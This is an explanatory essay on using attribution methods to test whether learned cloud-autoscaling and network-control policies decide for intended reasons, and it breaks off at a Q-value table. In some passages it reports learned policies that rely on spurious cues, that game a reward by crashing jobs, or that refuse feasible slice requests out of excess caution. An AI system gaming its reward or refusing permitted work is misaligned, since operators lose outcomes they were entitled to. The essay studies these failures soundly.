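# Checking whether a learned policy decides for the right reasons: attributions and the premises behind an action

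## Learned autoscalers and the decision to remove a machine

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Because training produces this function by trial and error, a policy can take the correct action for a reason its designers never intended, and the error shows only when conditions change. One way to look for such errors is to use attribution methods, which divide credit for a single decision among the policy's inputs. Cloud computing is a convenient example because the intended reason is easy to state. A controller should remove a machine when the machines it has are mostly idle.

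### Threshold rules

A company that runs its website in the cloud rents computers from a provider and pays for as long as it keeps them. These are usually virtual machines, each a share of a physical computer that works like a separate computer. The number of visitors varies over time. If the company rents too few machines, requests queue up, and if it rents too many, it pays for idle ones. An autoscaler is a controller that adds or removes computing resources as demand changes. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud*, Garí, Monge and colleagues (2020) distinguish horizontal scaling, which changes the number of machines, from vertical scaling, which changes the capacity of each one.

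The simplest autoscalers are threshold rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets customers set their own, and *Step and simple scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* gives a worked example. The rule depends on one number, such as average CPU utilization, the share of processor capacity in use. Between 40% and 60%, the group stays the same size. If utilization reaches 60%, a group of ten machines grows by 10%, to eleven. If utilization still climbs to 70%, the group grows by 30%, to fourteen (fractions of a machine round down). When utilization later falls to 40%, the group loses one machine, and at 30% it loses three more, which brings it back to ten.

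The gap between the two thresholds matters because removing a machine shifts its work to the others. If ten machines run at 49% utilization, removing one raises the other nine to about 54%. With thresholds at 50% and 52%, the controller would remove a machine, add it back, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. AWS calls this flapping and advises an adequate margin between the thresholds. A short delay also helps. The sample rule in AWS's *Create a step scaling policy for scale in* removes two machines only after average CPU utilization has stayed at the 40% threshold for two consecutive two-minute periods.

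Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many computers, replaces the steps with a proportion. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the controller checks every 15 seconds by default and computes

desired copies = current copies × (current utilization ÷ target utilization),

rounded up. Ten copies of a program at 30% utilization, with a target of 60%, become five. If the ratio lies within 10% of 1, the controller leaves things alone.

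The rule shows why such a controller removed a machine. Utilization had fallen to 40%, and the rule has no other input. Real configurations have a few more conditions, but these are also written down. For example, when Kubernetes scales down, it uses the largest size it has computed over the past five minutes.

### Learning the same task from reward

Thresholds take expertise to set, and a good setting for one hour or one application may be a bad one for the next. This is the usual argument for learning the policy instead. The controller observes the situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes the situation that results. In the simulated cloud of Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023), in *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management*, an observation consists of seven numbers, among them average CPU utilization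 and a measure of how long tasks have been waiting. The controller can do nothing, or add or remove a small, medium or large virtual machine. The reward is a bill with a minus sign:

reward = −(number of machines × hourly price + penalty for delay).

With a machine priced at $0.20 per hour and delay at $0.00001 per second, running one machine for an hour costs as much as 20,000 seconds of waiting. Removing an idle machine raises the reward, but removing a busy one lowers it once enough tasks back up.

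Training begins with a more or less random policy, usually a neural network with many adjustable weights. The algorithm tries actions, records the rewards, and adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out well more likely. It judges an action by all the rewards that follow, since removing a machine at ten in the evening may cause delays at midnight. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, maximizing r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99 and one step a minute, a reward 100 minutes away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

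Two kinds of network are common. One, the Q-network, outputs a value for each action, which estimates the total discounted reward if the controller takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The controller takes the action with the highest value. If the values are −3.1 for adding a machine, −2.8 for doing nothing and −2.6 for removing one, the controller removes a machine, since the estimated value of doing so is 0.2 higher than that of doing nothing. The values are negative because the reward is a penalty.

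An actor-critic policy has two outputs. The actor outputs a probability for each action, such as 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, and the controller samples an action from these probabilities. The critic outputs a single estimate of the total reward expected from the current state onward. During training, an action becomes more probable if it led to more reward than the critic estimated. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which much recent work on autoscaling uses, commonly trains policies of this kind.

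Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, trained a PPO policy that removes machines only indirectly, by adjusting settings once a minute. It chooses a utilization target (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) for Kubernetes' own autoscaler and a multiplier on the rate of incoming requests. On replayed traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, average response time stayed within 50 milliseconds for 98.8% of the run, compared with 43.5% under a fixed 50% target. Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026), in *VERA*, applied PPO to vertical scaling and tested the resulting policy on a live Google cluster. It reclaimed 31.6% of the available spare memory, whereas the standard Kubernetes tool would on average have raised the memory limit.

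Scores like these, like the reward, measure what a policy does. Designers can often fix a reward that encourages the wrong behavior. Pramono and colleagues noticed that a policy could cut a job's memory until the job crashed, recover slowly, and still gain overall from the efficiency reward it collected afterwards, so they made a crash end the training episode. Designers can't fix the reward this way when a policy behaves correctly throughout training but for the wrong reason, because there is no wrong behavior to penalize.

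### One workload, two policies

Suppose a service has low utilization only at night. Its traffic drops at ten every evening, utilization falls below 40%, and removing one machine brings utilization back into the normal band. Traffic returns at eight every morning, utilization passes 60%, and the service needs the machine again.

One policy for this workload removes a machine when utilization is below 40% and adds one when it is above 60%. Another removes a machine at 10 p.m. and adds one at 8 a.m., regardless of utilization. On the training workload, the two policies take the same action at every step and earn exactly the same reward. Scaling on a schedule is a reasonable way to run a service, and AWS's *Scheduled Auto Scaling actions* describes using it to "scale down at night when traffic is low". The only problem would be if the designers believed they had the first policy when they had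 the second.

| Situation | In training | Policy keyed to use | Policy keyed to the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in the evening, use low | every day | removes a machine | removes a machine |
| Eight in the morning, use high | every day | adds a machine | adds a machine |
| Ten in the evening, use high (a late sale) | never | adds a machine | removes a machine |
| Midday, use low (a public holiday) | never | removes a machine | does nothing |

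A policy could take any of three actions in each of the two situations that never arise in the training workload, so nine different functions agree on every situation that does arise. A real policy has many more inputs, most of them continuous, so far more functions fit the training workload.

Workloads of roughly this shape are common. In *Understanding Web Application Workloads and Their Applications* (2024), Aghili, Qin and colleagues grouped 3,191 days of traffic from twelve public datasets by the shape of the daily curve. Activity was concentrated in the daytime on 2,785 days and at night on 406, and weekends were overrepresented among the night-heavy days. The sample is lopsided, since Wikipedia supplies well over half the days and many of the other datasets date from the 1990s. Still, it suggests that a controller trained on a handful of ordinary weekdays could easily see no busy nights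 in training and then encounter them in use.

Current systems have both inputs. Shaikh and colleagues feed their policy thirteen numbers each minute, including average CPU utilization and two numbers that encode the time of day. They trained each policy on five days of traffic. Their traces are bursty, so time of day and utilization probably diverge more often than in the simplified example above, but the reward doesn't favor either input when the two coincide.

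Early in training, trial and error breaks the coincidence, because an exploring controller sometimes adds machines at midday for no good reason, which lowers utilization and puts examples of low use in daylight into the training data. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) explains that as training converges on one way of acting, the controller meets an ever narrower set of situations, and the policy's own regularity creates new correlations, an effect the paper calls policy confounding. In the example, once the controller reliably removes a machine at ten, the number of running machines also becomes a stand-in for the time of day. The paper's list of stand-ins from earlier experiments with other tasks includes timers. I expect algorithms such as PPO to be especially exposed, because they discard old experience after each round of updates.

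Rare exceptions in the training data may not help either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that should learn to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, training doesn't penalize the mouse for just going to the corner. They prove that if the share of training situations that separate the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, then some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal everywhere. Their theorem is about goals, but the same arithmetic applies to inputs. Suppose the return for an evening ranges from 0 at worst to 1 at best, and one evening in 200 brings a late rush. A policy keyed to the clock loses at most 1 on that evening and nothing on the others, so it loses at most 0.005 on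 average. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the optimum, it can stop at this policy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) shows that policies can behave identically even when their inputs influence them differently. Gross and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same data, varying only the random starting weights, to drive a simulated taxi through five jobs without running out of fuel. They then computed every situation each policy could reach, with its probability, instead of relying on sample runs. Eighty-two of the policies behaved identically and always finished the five jobs, but the ranking of the ten inputs by influence differed within that group. When the researchers tested five of the policies on seven jobs, the chance of finishing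 ranged from 0 to 1.

The experiment shows that no one could have distinguished the five policies using even a complete record of their good behavior on the original task. It does not show that the differences in ranking caused the differences in performance. It also does not directly test learning from reward, because these networks learned by imitating an optimal policy.

### Looking inside the decision

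The rankings in the taxi experiment come from attributions. An attribution is a number giving the share of one feature (an input to the policy, such as average CPU utilization) in the policy's output for one decision. The output might be the Q-value or the probability of removing a machine. Many methods compute attributions against a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of anything notable. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that the feature lowered it. In the night-time example, both policies remove a machine at ten in the evening. Ideally, nearly all of the attribution would be on utilization for one policy and on the clock for the other. Małota and colleagues proposed attributions as a way to check whether a policy removes a machine on the right premises. How useful attributions are for this check depends on how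 well they show whether the policy removes a machine because use is low.

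## What it means to decide for the right reason

Suppose an autoscaler removes a machine at ten in the evening, when average CPU utilization is 30%. An engineer reviewing the decision could make three claims about it:

- The action was correct.
- The policy removed the machine when use was low.
- The policy removed the machine because use was low.

The engineer can check whether the action was correct by looking at its effects, such as whether requests queued up on the remaining machines. The controller's logs are enough to check the "when" claim. If utilization was below 40% at all 500 removals in the logs, the claim is true of all 500. But the logs can't establish the "because" claim if low utilization and nightfall always coincide, since a policy based on the time of day would have produced the same logs. The "because" claim depends on what the policy would have done at 10 p.m. with utilization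 at 80%, and the logs don't include that case.

### The parts of a premise

A premise is a "because" claim specific enough to test. It has to state a dependence, a direction and a range of states.

Dependence means that changing the feature, with all the others fixed, changes the action. Let π(u, w) be the action the policy takes when utilization is u and the remaining features are w. If π(0.3, w) is "remove a machine", dependence requires that the policy do something else at some other value of u, perhaps 0.8. Direction here means that raising utilization prevents the removal and lowering it further never does. A policy that removed a machine at u = 0.3 but kept it at u = 0.1 would depend on utilization without fitting the premise.

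The range of a premise is the set of states in which the dependence and the direction both hold. Even a premise about a simple autoscaler needs a range. If the customer has set a minimum of two machines, an autoscaler running two will keep both however low utilization falls, so the premise can only cover states with three or more machines.

A stricter test also requires sufficiency, which means that within the range, low utilization leads to removal whatever the irrelevant features are. The designers have to decide which features are irrelevant. The day of the week might be, while response time probably isn't. A policy that removes a machine only if utilization is low and it is night passes the test for dependence on an idle night, since raising utilization stops the removal. It fails the test for sufficiency because it keeps every machine until dark on an idle public holiday.

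In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) formally define "because" in terms of sufficient reasons, for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would lose this guarantee if any fact were removed from the set. In their example, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have a previous application, high grades, or work experience. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she is a first-time applicant with no work experience. The only sufficient reason for admitting her is the exam together with the grades. Darwiche and Hirth use "because" only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason, so in their terms the classifier admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades.

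Their classifier is just a function from inputs to outputs. A premise is likewise a fact about how a function depends on its inputs, so a policy can have one without having beliefs or intentions. The AWS threshold rule, for example, removes a machine because utilization fell to 40%, without understanding why idle machines are wasteful.

### Two policies that agree on idle machines

Let u be utilization and v the number of machines running divided by the maximum the customer allows. Policy A scores removal as v(1 − u), which is the idle share of the maximum capacity. Policy B scores it as v alone. Suppose the controller removes a machine under either policy when the score is above 0.5.

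If 90% of the machines are running and completely idle, u = 0 and v = 0.9, and the scores are

A: 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9  
B: 0.9

If the same machines are 90% busy, u = 0.9 and the scores are

A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09  
B: 0.9

Policy A now keeps all the machines, while policy B removes one from a group that is close to its limit.

Training might never expose the difference. Suppose the simulated traffic is so light that the machines are almost completely idle whenever more than half of them are running. In those states the two scores are nearly equal. With half of the machines or fewer running, neither score can exceed 0.5. With traffic this light, the policies would take the same action almost every time and earn almost the same reward.

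The premise "it removes a machine because use is low" is false of B, since changing u never affects its score. For A, raising u by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1v, so the direction is right whenever any machines are running. But utilization changes A's action only when v is above 0.5. At v = 0.4, for example, the score can't exceed 0.4, so A keeps every machine at any level of utilization.

A tester would want a statement with numbers. When at least 70% of the machines are running, A always removes one if utilization is 20% or less, since 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and never removes one if utilization is 50% or more. Both claims hold at any hour because the formula does not use the time of day.

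### Correct actions and wrong premises

Whether an action is correct and whether it rests on the intended premise are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | Intended premise (policy A) | Other premise (policy B) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | Removes a machine at u = 0, v = 0.9, and traffic stays low | Removes a machine at u = 0, v = 0.9, and traffic stays low |
| Wrong action | Removes a machine at u = 0.1, v = 0.9, a minute before the morning rush | Removes a machine at u = 0.9, v = 0.9 |

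Performance tests score actions, so they compare the rows of this table. On a quiet night, both policies get full marks. Just before the morning rush, A loses points even though it uses the utilization figure exactly as its designers wanted.

The two wrong actions also need different repairs. Policy A is missing information, so the engineers could add a traffic forecast to its features and retrain it. Policy B has the utilization figure but ignores it, so it needs training data in which large groups of machines are busy. An engineer who concluded from A's mistake that it ignores utilization would fix the wrong problem.

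### When either of two conditions is enough

The definition gives a misleading result for a policy that removes a machine if utilization is low or if it is night. On a night with low utilization, the policy removes a machine. It would still remove one if utilization rose to 80%, because it is night, or if the time were noon instead, because utilization is low. Changing one feature at a time would therefore suggest that neither feature matters, although the policy's rule depends only on these two.

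Philosophers and lawyers know this problem from the but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. If only one of them had been absent, the forest would still have burned, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

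This can be fixed by varying sets of features together. In the forest, changing both facts prevents the fire but changing either one alone does not, so Halpern counts each as part of a cause. He also requires that the set contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise, he points out, if someone starts a fire by dropping a cigarette and happens to sneeze, the sneeze would count as part of the cause. On the idle night, setting utilization to 80% and the clock to noon together stops the removal, but neither change does so alone, so low use and the hour are both part of the cause.

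Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, note that common counterfactual explanations of machine-learning models rely on but-for reasoning and miss cases with several sufficient causes. Given a complete causal model, their algorithm provably finds every cause under Halpern's definition. They show that it is practical for models of up to 15 variables, but the computation it needs grows exponentially in the worst case. A policy with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 sets of features to consider, which is 127 for the seven features in Małota and colleagues' simulated cloud and 8,191 for the thirteen in Shaikh and colleagues' autoscaler. Each set also has many combinations of values to try.

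Changing several features at once can hide their effect on the answer, because the changes can cancel out. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that answers yes if Z is true and X and Y have the same value. When all three are true, changing X alone or Y alone reverses the answer, but changing both leaves it at yes. A tester therefore has to change single features first, then larger combinations.

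For the idle night, Darwiche and Hirth's theory yields two sufficient reasons, low use and the hour, so it does not support saying that the policy removes a machine "because" of either one alone. It does support saying that the policy would remove a machine even if use were high, because it is night. The designers most need to know this, since use would be high at night during a late sale. An engineer who checked only whether low use is among the policy's premises would find that it is and miss the danger. Stating the hours over which removal depends on use reveals the problem, because the designers want it to depend on use at all hours and in this policy it does so only by day.

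The order in which a program checks its inputs makes no difference to a premise, as long as the program takes the same action in every possible state. For example, a programmer could write the same rule so that it checks the clock first and reads the utilization figure only by day. Utilization would then play no part in the decision on an idle night. Halpern shows, however, that adding a detail of this kind to a causal model can change which event counts as the cause.

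### Unintended and spurious premises

An unintended premise is one the designers didn't expect, and it may be sound. It is spurious if it works only because of a correlation in training that may not hold in use. A plausible story about why the policy might have learned it is not enough to decide whether it is spurious.

Fettes, Karanth and colleagues (2023), in *Reclaimer*, trained a policy to divide processor cores among microservices, the small programs that together make up a web application. On two benchmark applications, the policy used 38% to 74% fewer cores on average than a threshold autoscaler and always met the target for response time. The researchers then computed attributions for 1,000 sampled inputs with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Some results were unsurprising, such as longer response times pushing the number of cores up.

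Other attributions looked backwards. For the web server that receives every user request, higher packet and byte counts went with fewer cores. Fettes and colleagues explain that these counts rise only when the server handles requests, not while requests wait in a queue. Very high counts would then mean that the server is working faster than it needs to and can spare some cores. For a service that screens uploaded images, higher memory use also went with fewer cores. They explain that the memory holds images the service has already screened and only has to forward.

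Both explanations make sense, but the paper reports no test of either. Byte counts would also rise if a redesign put larger images on every page. The web server would then be no further ahead of its queue, and cutting its cores could slow the site down. One way to test this case would be to feed the policy high byte counts together with long response times. In the paper's closest experiment, a policy trained on a hotel-booking application met the response-time target on a social media application after 120,000 further updates on data from the new application. Those updates could have changed its premises. The premise about packets and bytes is unintended, but whether it is spurious remains unknown.

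Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, examined a learned controller for industrial air compressors. Besides computing attributions, they fed the trained policy hand-built states, often extreme ones absent from the training data, to see whether it responded sensibly to changes in pressure and forecast demand.

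In a controller for telecom networks, the unintended premise has a visible drawback. A network slice is a portion of a network's computing power and bandwidth set aside for one customer. In *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control*, Asdikian, Amro and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to admit or refuse requests for slices, and used a separate optimization program to check whether each request would have fit. The policy never admitted a request that didn't fit. It admitted 42% of all requests, refused 29% for which there was no room, and refused the remaining 29% even though there was room. The researchers call this last behavior proactive rejection.

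When the policy proactively rejected requests, the largest attributions went to the state of the network, such as its free capacity and how well connected its nodes were. The processing power and bandwidth the customer had asked for ranked near the bottom. Asdikian and colleagues conclude that the policy refuses mainly because the network is congested, and that it is too cautious. Its designers would naturally assume instead that it refuses a request because the request doesn't fit.

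The reward they chose could well produce this caution. Admitting a request that fits earns its ratio of revenue to cost, r, which lies between 0 and 1. Admitting one that doesn't fit costs 0.4. Refusing earns 0.4 if the request doesn't fit and nothing if it does. If a request fits with probability p, admitting it has the higher expected immediate reward only when

p × r − 0.4(1 − p) > 0.4(1 − p), or p > 0.8 ÷ (r + 0.8).

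For r = 0.5, accepting a request is worthwhile only if it is at least 62% likely to fit. The policy's inputs are summary figures, such as free bandwidth and average path length, that don't always determine whether a request will fit, so refusing is often the better choice in doubtful cases.

The policy might also behave this way to save room for a more valuable customer, but the reward gives it little incentive to do so. Suppose that admitting a request worth 0.5 would leave no room for the next one. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.85, refusing the first request earns more total reward only if the next is worth about 0.99 or more, because correctly refusing the next one after admitting the first would earn 0.4.

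The requests in this experiment were similar, each needing three nodes with 5 to 20 units of processing power per node. Congestion was therefore a fair guide to whether a request would fit, and the researchers suggest this is why the policy relies on it. If customers started asking for much smaller slices, congestion would be a poor guide, and the policy might refuse requests that would easily fit. The premise is spurious to the extent that it depends on requests being alike. Varying the size of a request while holding the network fixed would show how much it depends on that, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

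An overlapping group applied the same approach to a policy that assigns connections to paths through an optical network. In *Beyond Performance*, Mehyeddine, Natalino and colleagues (2025) found that on one standard test network, plentiful free capacity on the third candidate path sometimes pushed the policy toward refusing a request. They interpreted this as strategic reservation for future demand. On a model of a German network, high free capacity on the candidate paths again contributed to refusal, more than low capacity did, but they called this a flaw in the model's reasoning. They judged it more harshly partly because every feature on the German network either pushed toward refusal or had no effect. Still, they interpreted very similar attributions in opposite ways and tested neither interpretation.

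### Why outcomes are not enough

Checking a policy's premise is useful because workloads change, and knowing the premise lets designers predict what will happen when they do. Anyone who knows that policy B ignores utilization can predict that it will shrink a busy group of machines, which they could not learn from its flawless record on idle ones. If the workload never changes, an operator can judge a policy by outcomes alone, and the premise of a policy keyed to the clock has no practical importance as long as the service stays fast and cheap.

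Measuring outcomes in more situations would help the operator, but thirteen inputs produce far too many situations to try them all. A stated premise narrows the search, and testing it by intervention amounts to measuring what the policy does in well-chosen situations. If the premise is that low use leads to removal at any hour, the situations to try are busy nights and idle middays.

A policy's wasted effort may not appear in the outcome that the operator measures. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. In one version, every factual question in training carried a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, and no math problem did. The researchers then added the tag to math problems, where searching doesn't help. On a set of grade-school problems, the model's search rate was 40.1%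 with the tag and 0.9% without it, but accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. Someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed the needless searches. A different cue lowered accuracy on the same problems by about 12 points, so operators can't assume such premises are harmless.

Operators also have to find out what went wrong when a controller misbehaves. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) lists opaque decisions among the problems of learned autoscalers, and describes the difficulty of validating and debugging them as a barrier to production use.

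### When the designers' premise is wrong

Checking a policy against the intended premise assumes that the premise is a good one. *Slack's Outage on January 4th 2021* describes a case at Slack, the workplace messaging company, where it was not. That morning, part of the AWS network connecting Slack's systems was overloaded and dropping data. Slack's web servers spent more of their time waiting for replies from other systems, which takes very little processing, so CPU utilization fell and the autoscaler removed web servers in the middle of the incident. This disconnected several engineers who had logged in to those machines to investigate.

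The network failure caused the outage, and the removals only made it harder to deal with. Slack's autoscaler also tracks how many of the servers' worker threads are occupied. As the threads filled up with waiting requests, it soon tried to add 1,200 servers within 15 minutes. The initial removals still belong in the lower left of the table above, because the autoscaler removed servers in response to low CPU use, as its designers intended, but the action was wrong.

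The intended premise also rested on a correlation. Low CPU use usually means there is little work to do, but that morning it meant the work was stuck. Checking that a policy acts on the intended premise shows only that it agrees with its designers, who may be mistaken. When a learned policy acts on a different premise, the designers should find out which premise suits the workload before they train the policy to follow theirs. For example, a policy that removed machines at low CPU use only while response times were short would fail a sufficiency test that treated response time as irrelevant, but it would probably have left Slack's web servers running.

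## How an action is attributed to the inputs

Policies A and B have short formulas, so an engineer can read their premises directly. A neural network has too many weights for that. The engineer can still run the network on any input and record its output, and can usually compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Attribution methods use these two operations.

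Policy A removes a machine when its score, v(1 − u), is above 0.5. Suppose utilization is u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, meaning that 80% of the maximum number of machines are running. The baseline is u = 0.5 and v = 0.5, a half-busy group at half its maximum size. The score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the baseline and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the actual state, so the policy removes a machine in the actual state but would not at the baseline. An attribution method has to divide the rise of 0.39 between the two features.

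### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes in the state, so it can miss what led to an action. In this state the gradient for utilization is −0.8, so a small rise in utilization lowers the score by about 0.8 times that rise. But if an actor already removes a machine with probability 0.999, its output is nearly flat and all its gradients may be close to zero, even though something about the state pushed the probability that high. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at an input of 0.

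Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For feature i,

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the output, x the input and x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line. Multiplying it by the distance the feature moved gives the feature's contribution to the change in output.

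For policy A, u falls from 0.5 to 0.2 along the line while v rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The gradient for u is −v, which averages −0.65, and the gradient for v is 1 − u, which averages 0.65. The attributions are therefore

utilization: (0.2 − 0.5) × (−0.65) = +0.195  
group size: (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.65 = +0.195

The attribution to utilization measures the effect of having u = 0.2 instead of 0.5. Higher utilization lowers the score, so this drop raises it. The attribution is therefore positive, and low use counts as a reason for removal.

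The two attributions add up to 0.39, the whole change in the score. This property, completeness, holds for integrated gradients on essentially any neural network. It also gives a useful check on the arithmetic, because a program can't usually solve the integral exactly and has to approximate it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

attributionᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

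The attributions for policy A add up to 0.4125 with four points, about 6% too high, and to 0.3945 with twenty, about 1% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise adding more points if the total doesn't match the change in output.

Integrated gradients requires an output with a useful gradient. Policy A's final action has no useful gradient because it changes abruptly at a score of 0.5 and is constant everywhere else. The same is true of a threshold rule's output. An engineer therefore has to attribute the score behind the action, which does have a useful gradient, but a feature can change the score a lot without changing the action.

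### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a payoff among people who produced it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. A vote needs a majority, so any two parties can pass it and no party can do so alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each, including the party with two seats, has a Shapley value of 1/3.

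For a policy, the features take the place of the parties. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. Then average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. Policy A has two features and therefore two orders:

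| Order | Contribution of utilization | Contribution of group size |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization first | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24 |
| Group size first | 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24 | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Average | +0.195 | +0.195 |

Either change alone raises the score by 0.15. Making both raises it by 0.39, 0.09 more than the two separate effects combined. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made splits the extra 0.09 equally between them.

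With more features, it is quicker to group the orders by which features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)].

Here n is the number of features, S ranges over all sets of features that leave out i, and f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

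Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing a payoff that meets four conditions:

- The contributions add up to the total change, which is completeness again.
- A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Two players who always have the same effect get equal shares.
- If the payoff is a weighted sum of two others, so is each player's share.

The second condition is the most useful for checking a premise. Policy B scores removal as v alone, so in the same state its score rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.8, and it too removes a machine. Both methods attribute 0 to utilization and +0.3 to group size. This gives the engineer evidence that low utilization plays no part in B's decision, which she couldn't tell from the action alone.

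This guarantee depends on replacing absent features with baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that versions that instead estimate the absent features from the known ones can credit a feature the policy ignores if it is correlated with one the policy uses.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on policy A, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. The first input is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The choice of baseline also affects both methods, sometimes drastically.

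Computing exact Shapley values means running the policy once for each set of features, so every added feature doubles the work. This is still quick for a small network with the thirteen features of Shaikh and colleagues' autoscaler. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, programs average over a random sample of feature orders or use an approximation such as KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

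### Perturbation saliency

A simpler approach is to spoil part of the input and see how much the output changes. It is popular for policies that observe images, where a single pixel means little and a map of important regions is easy to look at. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied it to policies that play video games. They first run the policy on the current frame and record its logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Next they blur a small patch of the frame, run the policy again, and compute

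saliency = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the logits).

They blur patches spaced five pixels apart, about 256 for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, and color the frame by how much each blur changes the policy's output. They chose blurring because a gray square would add edges and colors that might themselves affect the policy. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain.

An autoscaler's features are numbers, so the nearest equivalent is to replace one of them with its baseline value. For policy A in the idle state, setting utilization back to 0.5 lowers the score from 0.64 to 0.40, which gives a saliency of ½ × 0.24² = 0.0288. When the machines are busy, with u = 0.8 and v = 0.8, the same replacement raises the score from 0.16 to 0.40. The saliency is again 0.0288, because squaring the change removes its sign, which shows whether utilization favors removal or counts against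 it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values preserve the sign, and both give utilization +0.195 in the idle state and −0.195 in the busy one.

Perturbing one feature at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. For the policy that removes a machine if use is low or if it is night, both features have a saliency of zero on an idle night, because changing either one alone does not change the action. Shapley values computed against a busy midday give each feature half the credit, because whichever one changes first is enough for removal.

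Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, make a similar criticism of saliency maps and instead train a second network to produce a mask for each action. The network is trained so that the part of the image inside the mask leads the policy to choose that action, and the rest leads it to favor no action. In their tests on games and simulated driving, these masks were more faithful to the policy than the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues.

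### Which output to attribute

The example policy A had only one score to explain. A real policy has an output for each action, and often an estimate of future reward as well. An attribution computed for the wrong output can be correct for that output but fail to explain the action being checked.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else. "Because there was oxygen" is a true but useless answer to why a barn burned down, since the barns that didn't burn had oxygen too. The premise "it removes a machine because use is low" also implies an alternative, normally keeping the machine.

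Take the Q-values from the earlier example, −2.6 for removing a machine and −2.8 for doing nothing. Suppose the attributions were as follows:

| Output | At the baseline | Short waits | Low use | In this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of removing a machine | −3.8 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −2.6 |
| Value of doing nothing | −3.8 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

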